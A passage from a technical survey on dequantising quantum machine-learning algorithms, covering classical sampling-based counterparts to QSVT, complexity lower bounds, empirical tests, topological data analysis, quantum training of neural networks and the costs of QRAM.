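Other researchers soon dequantised algorithms for low-rank linear equations, support vector machines and semidefinite programs, each with a separate proof. *Sampling-based sublinear low-rank matrix arithmetic framework for dequantizing quantum machine learning* (Chia, Gilyén and colleagues, 2019) showed that all these results follow from the single fact that a classical computer can approximate the product of two matrices by sampling rows, in a time that doesn't depend on the matrices' size.

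Suppose A and B are two tables with a row for each of the same million users. The product AᵀB (where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped) is a sum of a million terms, one per user. Each term multiplies every entry in that user's row of A by every entry in the same user's row of B. To estimate the sum, the computer draws s users, with probability proportional to the squared length of their rows in A. It divides each chosen term by s times the probability of drawing it, then adds up the results. The estimate equals AᵀB on average, and its typical error is at most ‖A‖_F·‖B‖_F/√s, where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm of A. As with inner products, 10,000 draws are enough for a typical error of 1% of ‖A‖_F·‖B‖_F, whatever the size of the tables.

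Chia and colleagues used this to build a classical counterpart of QSVT. As in the recommendation algorithm, the computer samples rows of A to form a table R, then columns of R to form a small table C. It applies a slightly modified version of the desired function to the singular values of C, which gives a small square table U. The product RᵀUR approximates the transformed matrix, apart from a multiple of the identity. The computer stores only U and the indices of the sampled rows. The size of U depends on the Frobenius norm of A, the accuracy and the steepness of the function, but not on the dimensions of A.

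With this description, an algorithm can look up entries of the transformed matrix and draw random indices from its product with a vector, though it must reject some draws. The output of one calculation can therefore be the input of the next. On a quantum computer, block encodings can likewise be added, multiplied and transformed repeatedly.

Different functions then solve different tasks. As in QSVT, a step function gives recommendations, and 1/x, cut off for small x, solves regression problems. A narrow step around one singular value picks out one principal component.

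The method also works for support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. The quantum version reduces this search to a set of linear equations, which the classical routine for regression can solve. Chia and colleagues were the first to dequantise a quantum algorithm for discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate groups with known labels.

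They also improved the classical algorithm for semidefinite programs, which search for a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and satisfies a list of linear conditions. The proven bound on the running time had grown as the 57th power of the rank of the conditions. The new algorithm reduced this to the 11th power, but its bound also contains a factor of 1/ε⁴⁶, which is 10⁴⁶ for an error of ε = 0.1. The result rules out an exponential quantum speedup for the low-rank problem, but it does not provide a practical algorithm.

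Chia and colleagues' method works only for some of the ways to give QSVT a matrix. A QRAM provides a block encoding of A divided by its Frobenius norm, so the quantum running time grows with that norm, as the classical running time does. If A is sparse, a quantum computer can instead use a block encoding of A divided by the sparsity, and then a large Frobenius norm doesn't increase the running time. The method doesn't apply to algorithms that use this sparse encoding, including HHL.

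### Sampling with errors

Small errors in a quantum algorithm's input state change the probabilities of its results only slightly. The classical algorithms seemed more fragile because they divide by the entries they sample. In *Robust Dequantization of the Quantum Singular Value Transformation and Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, Le Gall (2023) examined whether this difference could restore a quantum advantage.

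Suppose a computer estimates the inner product of two vectors of length 1, u and v, by sampling indices from u. At one index, u has the entry 0.001 and v has the entry 0.5. When the computer draws this index, it returns 0.5/0.001 = 500. A perfect sampler draws it once in a million attempts, so the index adds 0.0005 to the average, which is correct. With a faulty sampler that draws it once in a thousand attempts, the index adds 0.5 instead, although the sampler's probabilities are off by only about 0.1% in total.

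Le Gall solved this problem by counting a draw as zero whenever the entry of u is too small compared with the entry of v. If the sampler's total error is ε, the cut-off is √(2ε) times the entry of v. In the example, the cut-off is about 0.022, so the troublesome value counts as zero. Zeroing draws adds its own error, but with this cut-off the two errors together are at most 2√(2ε), or about 0.09 in the example. Le Gall extended the idea to matrix products, and from there to recommendations, clustering and low-rank linear equations. The running times have the same powers as with perfect sampling. Le Gall found no quantum algorithm that has a classical match with perfect sampling but loses it when the sampling is slightly wrong.

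### How large is the remaining gap?

The first general classical algorithms were slow enough that a very large polynomial quantum speedup was still possible. The method of Chia and colleagues has to decompose a sampled table with at least about (‖A‖_F/ε)² rows and columns. Decomposition time grows roughly as the cube of that number, so the running time scales with about the sixth power of both ‖A‖_F and 1/ε. Some researchers conjectured that a gap of about this size was unavoidable.

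In *An Improved Classical Singular Value Transformation for Quantum Machine Learning*, Bakshi and Tang (2023) reduced the classical running time by skipping the decomposition. They calculate the polynomial one step at a time, using a standard recurrence in which each step depends on the previous two, and use random sampling to keep each step fast. For a polynomial of degree d, the proved bound on the running time fell from d²²·‖A‖_F⁶/ε⁶ to d¹¹·‖A‖_F⁴/ε². With d = 10, ‖A‖_F² = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound falls from 10³¹ to 10¹⁵.

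The table below lists proved running times for the main tasks, omitting constant factors and factors logarithmic in the size of the data. The largest singular value is 1, so ‖A‖_F² is the effective rank. The classical figures come from Tang for clustering, from Chia and colleagues for principal components, from Isogai and colleagues (discussed below) for random features, and from Bakshi and Tang for the rest.

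| Task | Quantum cost | Classical cost | First classical match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, keeping singular values above σ | ‖A‖_F/σ | ‖A‖_F⁴/(σ¹¹ε²) | 2018 |
| Supervised clustering | Z/ε | Z²/ε² | 2018 |
| First principal component, with a gap g to the second | ‖A‖_F/ε | ‖A‖_F⁶/(g⁶ε⁶) | 2018 |
| Low-rank regression | κ‖A‖_F·log(1/ε) | κ¹¹‖A‖_F⁴/ε² | 2018 |
| Simulating a low-rank quantum system for a time t | ‖A‖_F·t | t¹¹‖A‖_F⁴/ε² | 2019 |
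| Estimating one number after a polynomial of degree d | d‖A‖_F/ε | d¹¹‖A‖_F⁴/ε² | 2019 |
| Optimised random features | R | R¹⁸/δ⁶ | 2026 |

Researchers have continued to find classical matches for quantum algorithms on more tasks. For example, *Quantum (Inspired) D²-sampling with Applications* (2024) gives a quantum algorithm and its classical match for D²-sampling, a common way to choose starting points for clustering. D²-sampling picks data points with probability proportional to their squared distance from those already chosen.

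For regression with κ = 10, ‖A‖_F² = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the table give about 70 steps for the quantum computer and 10¹⁵ for the classical one. Both formulas are upper bounds that leave out constant factors, and either algorithm may need far fewer steps on a particular problem. The step counts also can't be compared as running times, because a quantum step is likely to take much longer than a classical one.

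The 70 steps also produce only a quantum state. Bakshi and Tang note that estimating a number from this state multiplies the number of steps by at least about another 1/ε, which brings it to 700. For tasks that need only a random sample, the number of steps may still depend only logarithmically on the error.

A classical user could also use the conjugate gradient method, which takes about N²·κ·log(1/ε) steps for a dense matrix with N rows and columns. With the same κ and ε, it reaches 10¹⁵ steps only when N is about 7 million. For smaller matrices, conjugate gradient has the better guarantee, so a quantum computer would have to beat it instead.

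### Why some gap must remain

Mande and Shao (2024), in *Lower bounds for quantum-inspired classical algorithms via communication complexity*, proved that no classical algorithm with sampling-and-query access can fully close the gap with quantum algorithms. In their proof, Alice and Bob each hold half the rows of a matrix, and a coordinator runs such an algorithm on the whole matrix. To draw a random row, the coordinator picks Alice or Bob with probability proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of their half, then asks that person for a draw. Each lookup or draw takes only a short message, so a fast algorithm would let the three of them solve the problem with very little communication.

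Some problems provably require a lot of communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of n zeros and ones, and want to know whether both lists have a 1 in the same position. In the worst case, they have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. To turn this into a question about singular values, each writes their list along the diagonal of a matrix that is zero everywhere else, and they stack the two matrices. For example, if Alice has (1, 0, 1, 0) and Bob has (0, 1, 1, 0), the third column of the stacked matrix contains two 1s, and the largest singular value is √2. If the lists had no 1 in the same position, it would be at most 1.

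Estimating the largest singular value therefore answers the question, so it must take about n lookups, ignoring logarithmic factors. The squared Frobenius norm of the stacked matrix is the number of 1s, which is proportional to n in the hard cases. So a classical algorithm needs at least about ‖A‖_F² lookups, while a quantum computer needs about ‖A‖_F.

Mande and Shao proved the same quadratic lower bound for regression, recommendations and the simulation of quantum systems. For clustering, the lower bound grows with data size at the same rate as the known classical algorithm's complexity, so the quantum advantage is only quadratic. In 2026, Chakrabarti and colleagues raised the lower bound for several of the other tasks to ‖A‖_F⁴, which matches the scaling of Bakshi and Tang's algorithm.

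In the regression example, the largest factor in the 10¹⁵ steps is κ¹¹, which is 10¹¹, while ‖A‖_F⁴ contributes a factor of only 100. Bakshi and Tang think the exponent of 11 can be lowered, though their techniques could not bring it below 5. With κ⁵, the total would be 10⁹ steps.

### Tests on real data

The large exponents left it unclear whether these algorithms were usable at all. In *Quantum-inspired algorithms in practice*, Arrazola, Delgado and colleagues (2019) wrote the first versions for linear equations and recommendations in Python and timed them against direct decomposition of the full matrix.

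The first test was to choose a portfolio from 474 stocks in the S&P 500, using five years of prices. The second was to predict film ratings from MovieLens, a public data set of 100,000 ratings by 611 users. The third used a large random matrix with a rank and condition number of only 5. The table's last column gives the typical relative error in an entry of the solution.

| Data | Matrix size | Quantum-inspired algorithm | Direct calculation | Typical error |
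|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 475 × 475 | 114 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 74% |
| MovieLens | 611 × 9,724 | 156 seconds | 2 seconds | 71% |
| Random, rank 5 | 40,000 × 20,000 | 2,470 seconds | 5,192 seconds | 9% |

On the real data, the quantum-inspired algorithms were slower and much less accurate. Most of the running time went into estimating inner products from random draws. Arrazola and colleagues note that at these sizes, it is better to sample a small table, decompose it, and calculate the inner products in full, as Frieze, Kannan and Vempala originally proposed. On the random matrix, the quantum-inspired algorithm was faster, and about 1,500 of its 2,470 seconds went into preparing the sampling probabilities, which a user could do in advance.

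The runs were still far faster than the proofs suggested. Arrazola and colleagues also tried artificial matrices with about 10¹⁵ rows, whose entries were computed from a formula instead of being stored. For a rank and condition number of 10, the proved bound was about 10²² operations even at a very loose accuracy, but the run finished in 29 hours. However, the typical error in its solution was above 400%. With a rank and condition number of 3, the run took 4.3 hours and the error was 41%. As the bounds predicted, the algorithms do badly as the rank and condition number rise. For linear equations, the tests suggested that this version's running time does grow as 1/ε⁶. Bakshi and Tang later achieved 1/ε² with a different algorithm.

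The algorithms have changed since these tests. Chepurko, Clarkson and colleagues (2020), in *Quantum-Inspired Algorithms from Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, showed that the earlier methods in effect used leverage scores, a standard tool for speeding up calculations on large matrices. A row's leverage score measures how much that row matters to a fit, given all the other rows. By using leverage scores explicitly, they obtained algorithms for recommendations and regression that are simpler, faster or both, and reported that these worked well on real data sets.

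Tang had expected something of this kind in 2018. Sampling-and-query access limits a classical computer to what a QRAM's data structure permits, but a programmer who can read the whole data set once can organise it better. A dequantised algorithm shows that a speedup is not exponential, but it may not be the fastest classical method.

### Learning with optimised random features

By 2020, reliance on low rank was a reason to doubt any claim of an exponential speedup. Algorithms such as HHL required sparse matrices instead, which limited the problems they could handle. In *Learning with Optimized Random Features*, Yamasaki, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) proposed a quantum algorithm that speeds up kernel methods without requiring low rank or sparsity. Kernel methods make predictions about a new data point from its similarity to known examples.

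Comparing every pair of examples is slow in a large dataset, so programmers often use random features instead. The computer draws a set of random waves, records the height of each wave at each data point, and fits an ordinary linear model to these heights. Usually, the similarity measure alone determines how likely each wave is to be drawn. Optimised random features also take the data into account and favour the most useful waves, so fewer waves give the same accuracy.

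The hard part is sampling waves with the right probabilities. If each data point has D coordinates that can each take G values, there are G^D possible points, and the direct method inverts a matrix with one row per point. For 20 coordinates with ten values each, the matrix has 10²⁰ rows. Yamasaki and colleagues used QSVT to do this inversion in time proportional to D, which was exponentially faster than any known classical algorithm.

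*A Quantum-Inspired Dequantization Method for Diagonally Weighted Matrix Functions* (Isogai, Murao and Yamasaki, September 2026) gave a classical algorithm for the same task that also runs in time polynomial in D. This dequantised the 2020 proposal, whose first author, Hayata Yamasaki, is also the last author of the 2026 paper.

The matrix to be inverted has the form λI + WKW. K contains the similarity of every pair of possible points, and may be dense and have full rank. W is diagonal, and each diagonal entry is the square root of the share of the data found at that point. λI is a small multiple of the identity that keeps the inverse from becoming too large. Chia and colleagues' method would need sampling access to WKW, which is not available. But a classical computer can sample from W by picking a data point at random, and it can estimate any single entry of K.

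Isogai and colleagues use this access to reduce the problem to the points that hold the most data:

1. The computer draws data points at random to find the "heavy" points, whose share of the data is above a threshold. The shares add up to 1, so at most 100 points can hold 1% or more each. About 920 draws find all of these with a probability of at least 99%, even if there are 10²⁰ possible points.
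2. It treats the shares of all other points as zero. The only part of WKW that remains is a small block with a row and a column for each heavy point.
3. It estimates the entries of K within this block and inverts the block by standard methods. Outside the block, the inverse is simply 1/λ along the diagonal.
4. It uses this compact inverse to estimate how useful different waves are, and draws one accordingly.

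Leaving out the light points changes the matrix in proportion to the threshold on the entries of W, and λ limits how much the inversion can magnify this change. The method therefore does not need K to be low-rank or sparse. But a smaller λ or higher accuracy requires a lower threshold and a larger block.

The classical algorithm needs much more computation as R grows, where R is the largest weight that the similarity measure gives to any wave, divided by λ. The computation grows in proportion to R for the quantum algorithm and to R¹⁸/δ⁶ for the classical one, where δ is the allowed error in the probabilities. For R = 10 and δ = 0.1, ignoring other factors, the figures are 10 and 10²⁴. For R = 2 and the same δ, the classical figure falls to about 3 × 10¹¹. Isogai and colleagues do not claim that these powers are the best possible. The exponential speedup disappears only if R and 1/δ grow no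 faster than a power of D. Under that condition, a quantum computer gives no exponential speedup in any part of the learning procedure, because the rest of it was already classical.

*Winning Lottery Tickets in Neural Networks via a Quantum-Inspired Classical Algorithm* (2026) uses a classical simulation designed for its problem, because standard sampling techniques also did not apply directly there. (A "winning ticket" is a small part of a neural network that can learn a task about as well as the whole.) In both cases, the lack of a ready-made classical method was weak evidence of a quantum advantage. A quantum computer often builds the matrix it needs from simpler parts, and Isogai and colleagues' result shows that access to those parts can be enough for a classical algorithm too.

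## Which linear-algebra speedups have no classical match, and does AI meet their conditions?

Every classical match described so far depends on a small sample of rows, columns or data points that can represent the rest. Sparse matrices of high rank have no such sample, and HHL still inverts well-conditioned ones exponentially faster than any known classical algorithm. There is good evidence that no classical algorithm will ever fully remove this advantage. But AI benefits only if some useful learning problem can be written as such an inversion, needs only a short answer, and uses data that a quantum computer can load efficiently.

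### Why sampling fails for sparse matrices

The identity matrix has 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All its singular values are 1, so with N rows its squared Frobenius norm is N. Its rows all have the same length, so sampling by squared length picks them uniformly at random, and each has a nonzero entry in only one column. After a thousand draws from a matrix with a trillion rows, the computer has information about at most a thousand columns. In a table of customers and products, by contrast, every row mixes the same few patterns, so a thousand rows can reveal nearly all of those patterns.

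The identity matrix is trivial to invert, but sampling fails in the same way for any large matrix that is sparse and well-conditioned. If a matrix has N rows, its largest singular value is 1 and all the others are at least 1/κ, then its squared Frobenius norm is at least N/κ². With a trillion rows and κ = 10, that is 10 billion. The running time of Bakshi and Tang's algorithm grows with the square of this number, which is 10²⁰, before any other factors. With ten nonzero entries per row and an error of 1%, the conjugate gradient method needs only about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps for the same matrix, so sampling is slower here than a method that reads the whole matrix.

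### What a full classical match would imply

The failure of one classical method doesn't rule out a better one. The stronger evidence is that inverting sparse, well-conditioned matrices is BQP-complete, meaning that a quantum computer can do it in polynomial time and that a fast classical method for it would give one for every other problem in BQP.

Harrow and colleagues proved this with the clock construction described earlier, which turns a quantum circuit with T gates into the matrix A = I − e^(−1/T)·U. Because U preserves the length of every vector, the term e^(−1/T)·U shortens each one by a fraction of about 1/T. Subtracting the result from the original vector leaves a vector roughly between 1/T and 2 times the original length, so κ is at most about 2T. For a circuit with 100 qubits and 1,000 gates, κ is below about 2,000, but the matrix has 4 × 10³³ rows and an effective rank of about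 half that, so HHL can handle it but sampling cannot.

A classical algorithm that matched HHL on all such matrices would make BPP equal to BQP. Tang accepts this limit on dequantisation and says that training quantum Boltzmann machines, a quantum version of an early kind of neural network, is also BQP-complete.

The construction also shows a limit on quantum computers. Since κ grows with the number of gates, a quantum algorithm whose running time depended only on log κ could simulate a circuit of 2ⁿ gates in time polynomial in n. BQP would then equal PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no time limit. Almost nobody believes the two are equal, so quantum algorithms are likely to keep requiring a moderate condition number, whatever the hardware.

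BQP-completeness concerns the hardest sparse matrices. Many others are easy for ordinary computers, and the hard ones are often hard because κ is large or the answer must be very precise.

### Where sparse matrices become hard

In *Dequantizing the Quantum Singular Value Transformation*, Gharibian and Le Gall (2021) worked out how much of QSVT a classical computer can match when the matrix is sparse. Their algorithm applies a polynomial of degree d to the singular values of a matrix A, multiplies the result by a vector u, and estimates the inner product with another vector v.

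It does this without writing down any of the large vectors. A single entry of Au depends on at most s entries of u, where s is the sparsity. An entry of A²u depends on at most s² entries of u, and an entry of Aᵈu on at most sᵈ. The computer can therefore calculate any one entry of the final vector from a small part of the data. It draws random indices from v, calculates the matching entries, and averages them as in Tang's inner-product method.

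With ten nonzero entries per row, the classical algorithm needs about 10,000 lookups to compute one entry for a polynomial of degree 4 and about 10²⁰ for degree 20. It is therefore efficient as long as the degree stays fixed while the matrix grows. The quantum algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the degree.

The polynomial's degree depends on the precision the user needs. Suppose the user wants to know whether the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix is below 0.3 or above 0.4. A polynomial that is close to 1 up to 0.3 and close to 0 from 0.4 onwards can separate the two cases. If the thresholds are 0.300 and 0.301, the polynomial has to fall 100 times as steeply, and its degree rises by about the same factor.

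Gharibian and Le Gall applied this to a central problem in chemistry, estimating the lowest energy of a quantum system. For a system of n particles, that energy is the smallest eigenvalue of a sparse matrix whose size grows exponentially with n. Chemists often have a rough guess at the lowest-energy state from a standard approximation, which typically recovers 99% of the energy. Given a good enough guess, a classical computer can estimate the energy in polynomial time to any fixed precision, measured relative to the matrix's largest eigenvalue. But if the allowed error must shrink as a power of 1/n, the problem is BQP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in BQP.

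Chemistry needs the finer precision because the usual target is an absolute error of about 1.6 thousandths of a hartree, the standard unit of energy for molecules, while the largest eigenvalue grows with the size of the molecule. This makes chemistry a strong candidate for a lasting quantum advantage, although the proof covers only the worst cases and a good starting guess isn't always available.

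Matrix inversion is BQP-complete even at fixed precision, because the degree of a polynomial approximating 1/x must grow with the condition number κ. If κ is also fixed, the degree stays fixed too, and a classical computer can invert the matrix efficiently in HHL's limited sense of estimating one property of the solution.

### Three proposals for learning

Researchers have looked for learning problems that use this kind of linear algebra without relying on low rank. Three proposals stand out for their fairly explicit conditions.

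| Proposal | Main conditions | Output | Trained weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topological data analysis | Very many groups of data points that all lie close together, and holes in a large share of them | An estimate of the number of holes in the data | No |
| Training very wide networks | QRAM, and training examples that are not too similar | The sign of one prediction | No |
| Training sparse networks | Few nonzero weights, small learning steps, and errors that shrink during training | A quantum state that encodes the weights | Yes, if few of them are nonzero |

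### Counting holes in data

Topological data analysis describes the shape of a data set by counting its holes. The user links every pair of data points closer than a chosen distance. Any k + 1 points that are all linked to one another form a k-dimensional simplex. Three such points form a filled triangle, and four form a solid tetrahedron. The Betti number βₖ counts the k-dimensional holes, so β₀ is the number of separate pieces, β₁ the number of loops and β₂ the number of enclosed hollows. The surface of a doughnut has one piece, two independent loops and one hollow.

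Calculating β₉ for just 100 data points can involve an enormous matrix. The matrix has one row for each set of ten points that forms a simplex, out of 17 trillion possible sets, and β₉ is the number of its zero eigenvalues. Seth Lloyd, Silvano Garnerone and Paolo Zanardi proposed a quantum algorithm that needs only one main qubit per data point, which is 1 if the point belongs to the simplex and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm prepares a random ten-point simplex, measures an eigenvalue by phase estimation, and repeats. The share of runs that return zero estimates β₉ divided by the number of ten-point simplices. The computer works out the matrix from the links between points, so it needs no large QRAM, and Tang's low-rank methods don't apply.

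*Average-case hardness of Betti number estimation* (Strelchuk, Subramanian and Wesołowski, 2026) lists the conditions for this algorithm to be fast. A large enough share of the possible groups must be simplices, because otherwise the computer takes too long to find one. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue must not be too close to zero. The ratio of holes to simplices must not be exponentially small.

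Data with enough simplices rarely have enough holes. Schmidhuber and Lloyd (2022) found in *Complexity-Theoretic Limitations on Quantum Algorithms for Topological Data Analysis* that for randomly placed points, the Betti numbers, which count holes, almost never grow faster than the number of points, while the number of simplices can grow exponentially. With 100 holes and 10 trillion simplices, only one run in 100 billion would return a zero.

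Later quantum algorithms search for the holes more efficiently. Their running time grows with the square root of the ratio of possible simplices to holes (βₖ). For 100 points, groups of ten and 100 holes, that square root is about 400,000, while the best classical method that Schmidhuber and Lloyd considered takes about 17 trillion steps. They conclude that the speedup is roughly quadratic in almost all cases and at best quartic.

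Schmidhuber and Lloyd also showed that a much better quantum algorithm is unlikely to exist. Calculating a Betti number exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Approximating it to within a constant factor is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether such a puzzle has any solution. Both results hold even if the data have very many simplices. Most researchers believe quantum computers can't solve #P-hard or NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

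The proof for exact counting turns a logical formula into a set of linked points. For the formula "(X or not Y) and (not X or Y)", the result has 8 points, 18 links, 10 triangles and 1 tetrahedron. Adding and subtracting these in turn gives the Euler characteristic, 8 − 18 + 10 − 1 = −1. With two variables, the number of solutions is 1 minus the Euler characteristic, so here it is 1 − (−1) = 2. The two solutions are X and Y both true, and X and Y both false. The Euler characteristic also equals the alternating sum of the Betti numbers, β₀ − β₁ + β₂ − …, so a fast way to calculate Betti numbers would also be a fast way to count solutions.

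Such hard cases might never come up in practice. Strelchuk and colleagues therefore studied random graphs, in which each pair of n points has a link with probability 1/2. Suppose someone may also have secretly linked every pair within a group of k points. If k is between about 2·log n and √n, nobody has found an efficient way to detect the group in three decades of trying. If the user discards all simplices with more than k − 1 points, the hidden group becomes a hollow shell, which for k = 4 is a tetrahedron with four faces and no interior. The shell adds a hole of a kind that the random graph almost certainly lacks, so an estimate of the Betti number with an error below 1/2 would reveal the group.

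So if detecting the hidden group is hard for classical computers, estimating Betti numbers on these graphs is too. Strelchuk and colleagues had to introduce a new conjecture that detection is hard for quantum computers, and it hasn't had decades of scrutiny. They don't claim that these graphs resemble the data people analyse.

The hard step is finding the simplices when the data contain only links between pairs. Schmidhuber and Lloyd argue that the exponential advantage returns if the data list the simplices directly, as a social network lists its groups and their members. *New aspects of quantum topological data analysis* (2025) looks for efficient quantum algorithms that use richer input of this kind. *A streamlined quantum algorithm for topological data analysis with exponentially fewer qubits* (2022) reports that, for one family of graphs with unusually many holes, the quantum speedup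 over textbook methods is larger than any polynomial. It also describes a classical algorithm that estimates the share of holes by random sampling, though under stricter conditions than the quantum algorithm.

Topological data analysis produces a few numbers that summarise a data set, and it isn't clear that leading AI systems have any use for them. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap*, Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues (2025) surveyed quantum algorithms that might speed up deep learning and knew of no leading model that uses topological data analysis to process its data.

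### Training very wide networks

Zlokapa, Neven and Lloyd (2021), in *A quantum algorithm for training wide and deep classical neural networks*, applied quantum linear algebra to neural networks. As a network's layers get wider, training it by gradient descent (adjusting the weights in many small steps that reduce the error) behaves more and more like a linear method. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network's average prediction for a new example is k·K⁻¹y. The vector y lists the labels of the n training examples, each +1 or −1. K is an n-by-n table of similarities between training examples, calculated with a formula called the neural tangent kernel. The vector k lists the new example's similarity to each training example.

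K has full rank, so the low-rank classical methods don't apply. In a deep enough network, K's off-diagonal entries, which measure the similarity between different training examples, are almost zero. The condition number is then at most (1 + 1/n)/(1 − 1/n), or about 1.004 for 512 examples. Zlokapa and colleagues keep about log n entries in each row, set the rest to zero, and invert the resulting sparse matrix on a quantum computer. The running time grows only as a power of log n. They also give a simpler version that keeps only the diagonal and requires no inversion.

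The data must already be in a QRAM, and no two training examples may be too similar. The final step measures the sign of an inner product, which is quick only if the two vectors overlap enough. Zlokapa and colleagues tested this last condition on an ordinary computer, using up to 512 images of handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST, a standard test set. The number of measurements needed grew no faster than the logarithm of the number of images.

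The result is a yes-or-no answer for one new image, and each further image needs another run. Gundlach and colleagues object that this isn't properly training, because it produces no weights that could be used on an ordinary computer.

A large κ makes sparse inversion hard for classical computers, but here κ is close to 1. In the diagonal version, the prediction is the sign of the inner product of k and y, which adds up the training examples' labels, each weighted by its example's similarity to the new one. A classical computer can estimate this sign by picking training examples at random and averaging their weighted labels. If c is the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1, the formula for random draws gives about 1/c² draws to find the sign. The quantum algorithm also repeats its final measurement about 1/c² times.

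In the MNIST test, the diagonal version was as accurate as the exact calculation, so random sampling would have done just as well. Keeping log n entries per row doesn't help the quantum computer much either. κ is so close to 1 that a low-degree polynomial is enough to invert the matrix, and Gharibian and Le Gall's classical method can handle such polynomials. For the type of network the proof covers, the exponential speedup is therefore over gradient descent, not over the best classical algorithm.

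A quantum speedup is harder to rule out for the second network that Zlokapa and colleagues tested, a 101-layer convolutional network (a type common in image recognition). For this network, the off-diagonal entries improved accuracy, and κ may grow with log n, which would slow the classical method. But the only evidence for a speedup here comes from small numerical tests.

### Training sparse networks

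*Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to get actual weights out of a quantum computer. The method turns the whole training process into a single system of linear equations and solves it with a variant of HHL.

Gradient descent is usually nonlinear, meaning each update involves products of weights. Carleman linearisation treats these products as extra unknowns. Suppose a network has one weight w, and each training step replaces it with 0.9w − 0.1w². If v stands for w², the update is 0.9w − 0.1v, which is linear. The exact update for v is 0.81v plus terms in w³ and w⁴, which the method drops because they are small when w is small. Starting from w = 0.1, two steps of the exact rule give 0.07931 and two steps of the linear version give 0.07929.

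A network with 103 million weights has about 10¹⁶ pairwise products of weights. A classical computer couldn't store them all, but the amplitudes of about 54 qubits can encode them. The equations for all T training steps form one large matrix, in which each block of rows connects one step to the next. HHL produces a state that contains the weights at every step. The running time is proportional to T, or T² under weaker conditions, and otherwise grows only as a power of log n and 1/ε, where n is now the number of weights.

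This works only if the training process meets several conditions:

- The network must be sparse, so that each weight's update depends on few other weights.
- Most weights must be zero, both at the start and at the end, because otherwise loading and reading them takes too long.
- Training must be dissipative, which means that small errors shrink from one step to the next, as they do in the example with one weight. If they grew instead, the error from the dropped terms would build up. Dissipation also keeps the condition number below about 2T.
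- The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, must be small.
- Somebody must be able to write the update rule as an explicit polynomial. Liu and colleagues note that the effort this takes may grow with the size of the network.

The researchers tested these conditions on classical computers with image-recognition networks. They trained a network of 7 million weights normally, then kept only the largest 10% of the weights. During further training, their measure of error fell at first and then grew exponentially. To prevent this growth, they propose reading out the weights and reloading them every 100 steps, but doing so reduced accuracy each time. For a network of 103 million weights, they checked only whether training was dissipative. They expect language models to behave similarly but did not test one.

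The trained weights can be read out, but doing so takes many measurements and steps. *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) examined the readout method, which first measures the state repeatedly to find the large weights. Finding r of them takes about r·log r measurements, and estimating their values then takes a number of steps proportional to r³/ε². The method is efficient only if r stays about the same as the network grows. If 10% of the weights are kept, r grows in proportion to the total number of weights, n. For the larger network, r would be about 10 million and r³ about 10²¹. Even the best possible readout of all n weights needs at least about n/ε² copies of the state, which removes the exponential speedup.

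Liu and colleagues claim a speedup only over known forms of gradient descent. No classical match is known, since κ grows with the number of training steps. But when Wolf and colleagues included all the hardware and readout overhead, the quantum method was faster only for networks with more than 10²⁰ weights and training runs of more than 10¹⁹ seconds (about 300 billion years).

Large language models don't fit these conditions well. They have hundreds of billions of weights or more, most of their matrices are dense, and the company that trains one needs all the trained weights. Some models use sparse matrices to save computation, but Gundlach and colleagues know of no quantum algorithm that would speed up these calculations and still return the same output. They are "highly skeptical" of exponential speedups for training, and add that few researchers have followed up on the proposals.

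### How QRAM works

A quantum computer can calculate the entries of some sparse matrices from a formula as it needs them. Measurements, images and text don't follow a formula, so it has to look them up. For large data sets, most proposals assume it does this with quantum random access memory (QRAM).

The best-known design is the bucket brigade, which Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone published in 2008. The stored entries sit at the bottom of a binary tree, and every branching point has a small quantum device called a router. A router can be in a waiting state or can direct incoming qubits to the left or right. With eight entries there are seven routers, and a lookup of address 101 works as follows:

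1. All seven routers start in the waiting state.
2. The first address qubit, a 1, enters the top router and sets it to "right".
3. The second qubit, a 0, goes right at the top router and sets the next one to "left".
4. The third qubit, a 1, goes right, then left, and sets the router it reaches to "right".
5. Another qubit follows this path down to the entry, picks up its value and returns the same way.
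6. The address qubits leave in reverse order, which puts the routers back into the waiting state.

If the address is a superposition, the tree holds a superposition of paths. Lookup time grows only with the depth of the tree, but the number of routers is one less than the number of entries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that current language-model data sets contain about 10¹³ tokens (words or parts of words). A QRAM with one entry per token would need about 10¹³ working quantum routers.

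The design tolerates errors better than you would expect from this number. For any one address, only the routers along its path have to work, and a faulty router elsewhere mostly affects other addresses. Connor Hann and colleagues proved in 2021 that the error of a lookup grows with about the square of log N, not with N. For 10¹³ entries, that square is about 1,900, so if each router fails once in 100,000 steps, a lookup has an error of about 2%.

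The errors add up over many lookups. For the linear equations in the earlier HHL example, the best quantum algorithm needs roughly 1,500 lookups. Keeping the total QRAM error below 10% with 10¹³ entries would require each router to fail no more than about once in 30 million steps. A quantum search through the same entries needs about 3 million lookups, so its routers could fail no more than about once in 60 billion steps.

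### Could the same hardware solve the problem classically?

Error correction could in principle make routers this reliable, but each router would then consist of many physical qubits that classical electronics would have to monitor constantly. In a 2023 survey of QRAM, Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew call a QRAM "active" if it needs such outside control at every lookup. They argue that an active QRAM requires control hardware in proportion to its number of entries, and that in many applications the same hardware could run a very fast classical algorithm instead.

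In the HHL example with a trillion unknowns, the conjugate gradient method takes 4.6 quadrillion steps on one processor. A trillion simple processors sharing the work would each take about 4,600 steps, not counting the time spent exchanging results. They would also return every entry of the solution, which HHL does not. The quantum algorithm looks exponentially faster only because the comparison allows it a trillion working parts but limits the classical algorithm to one processor.

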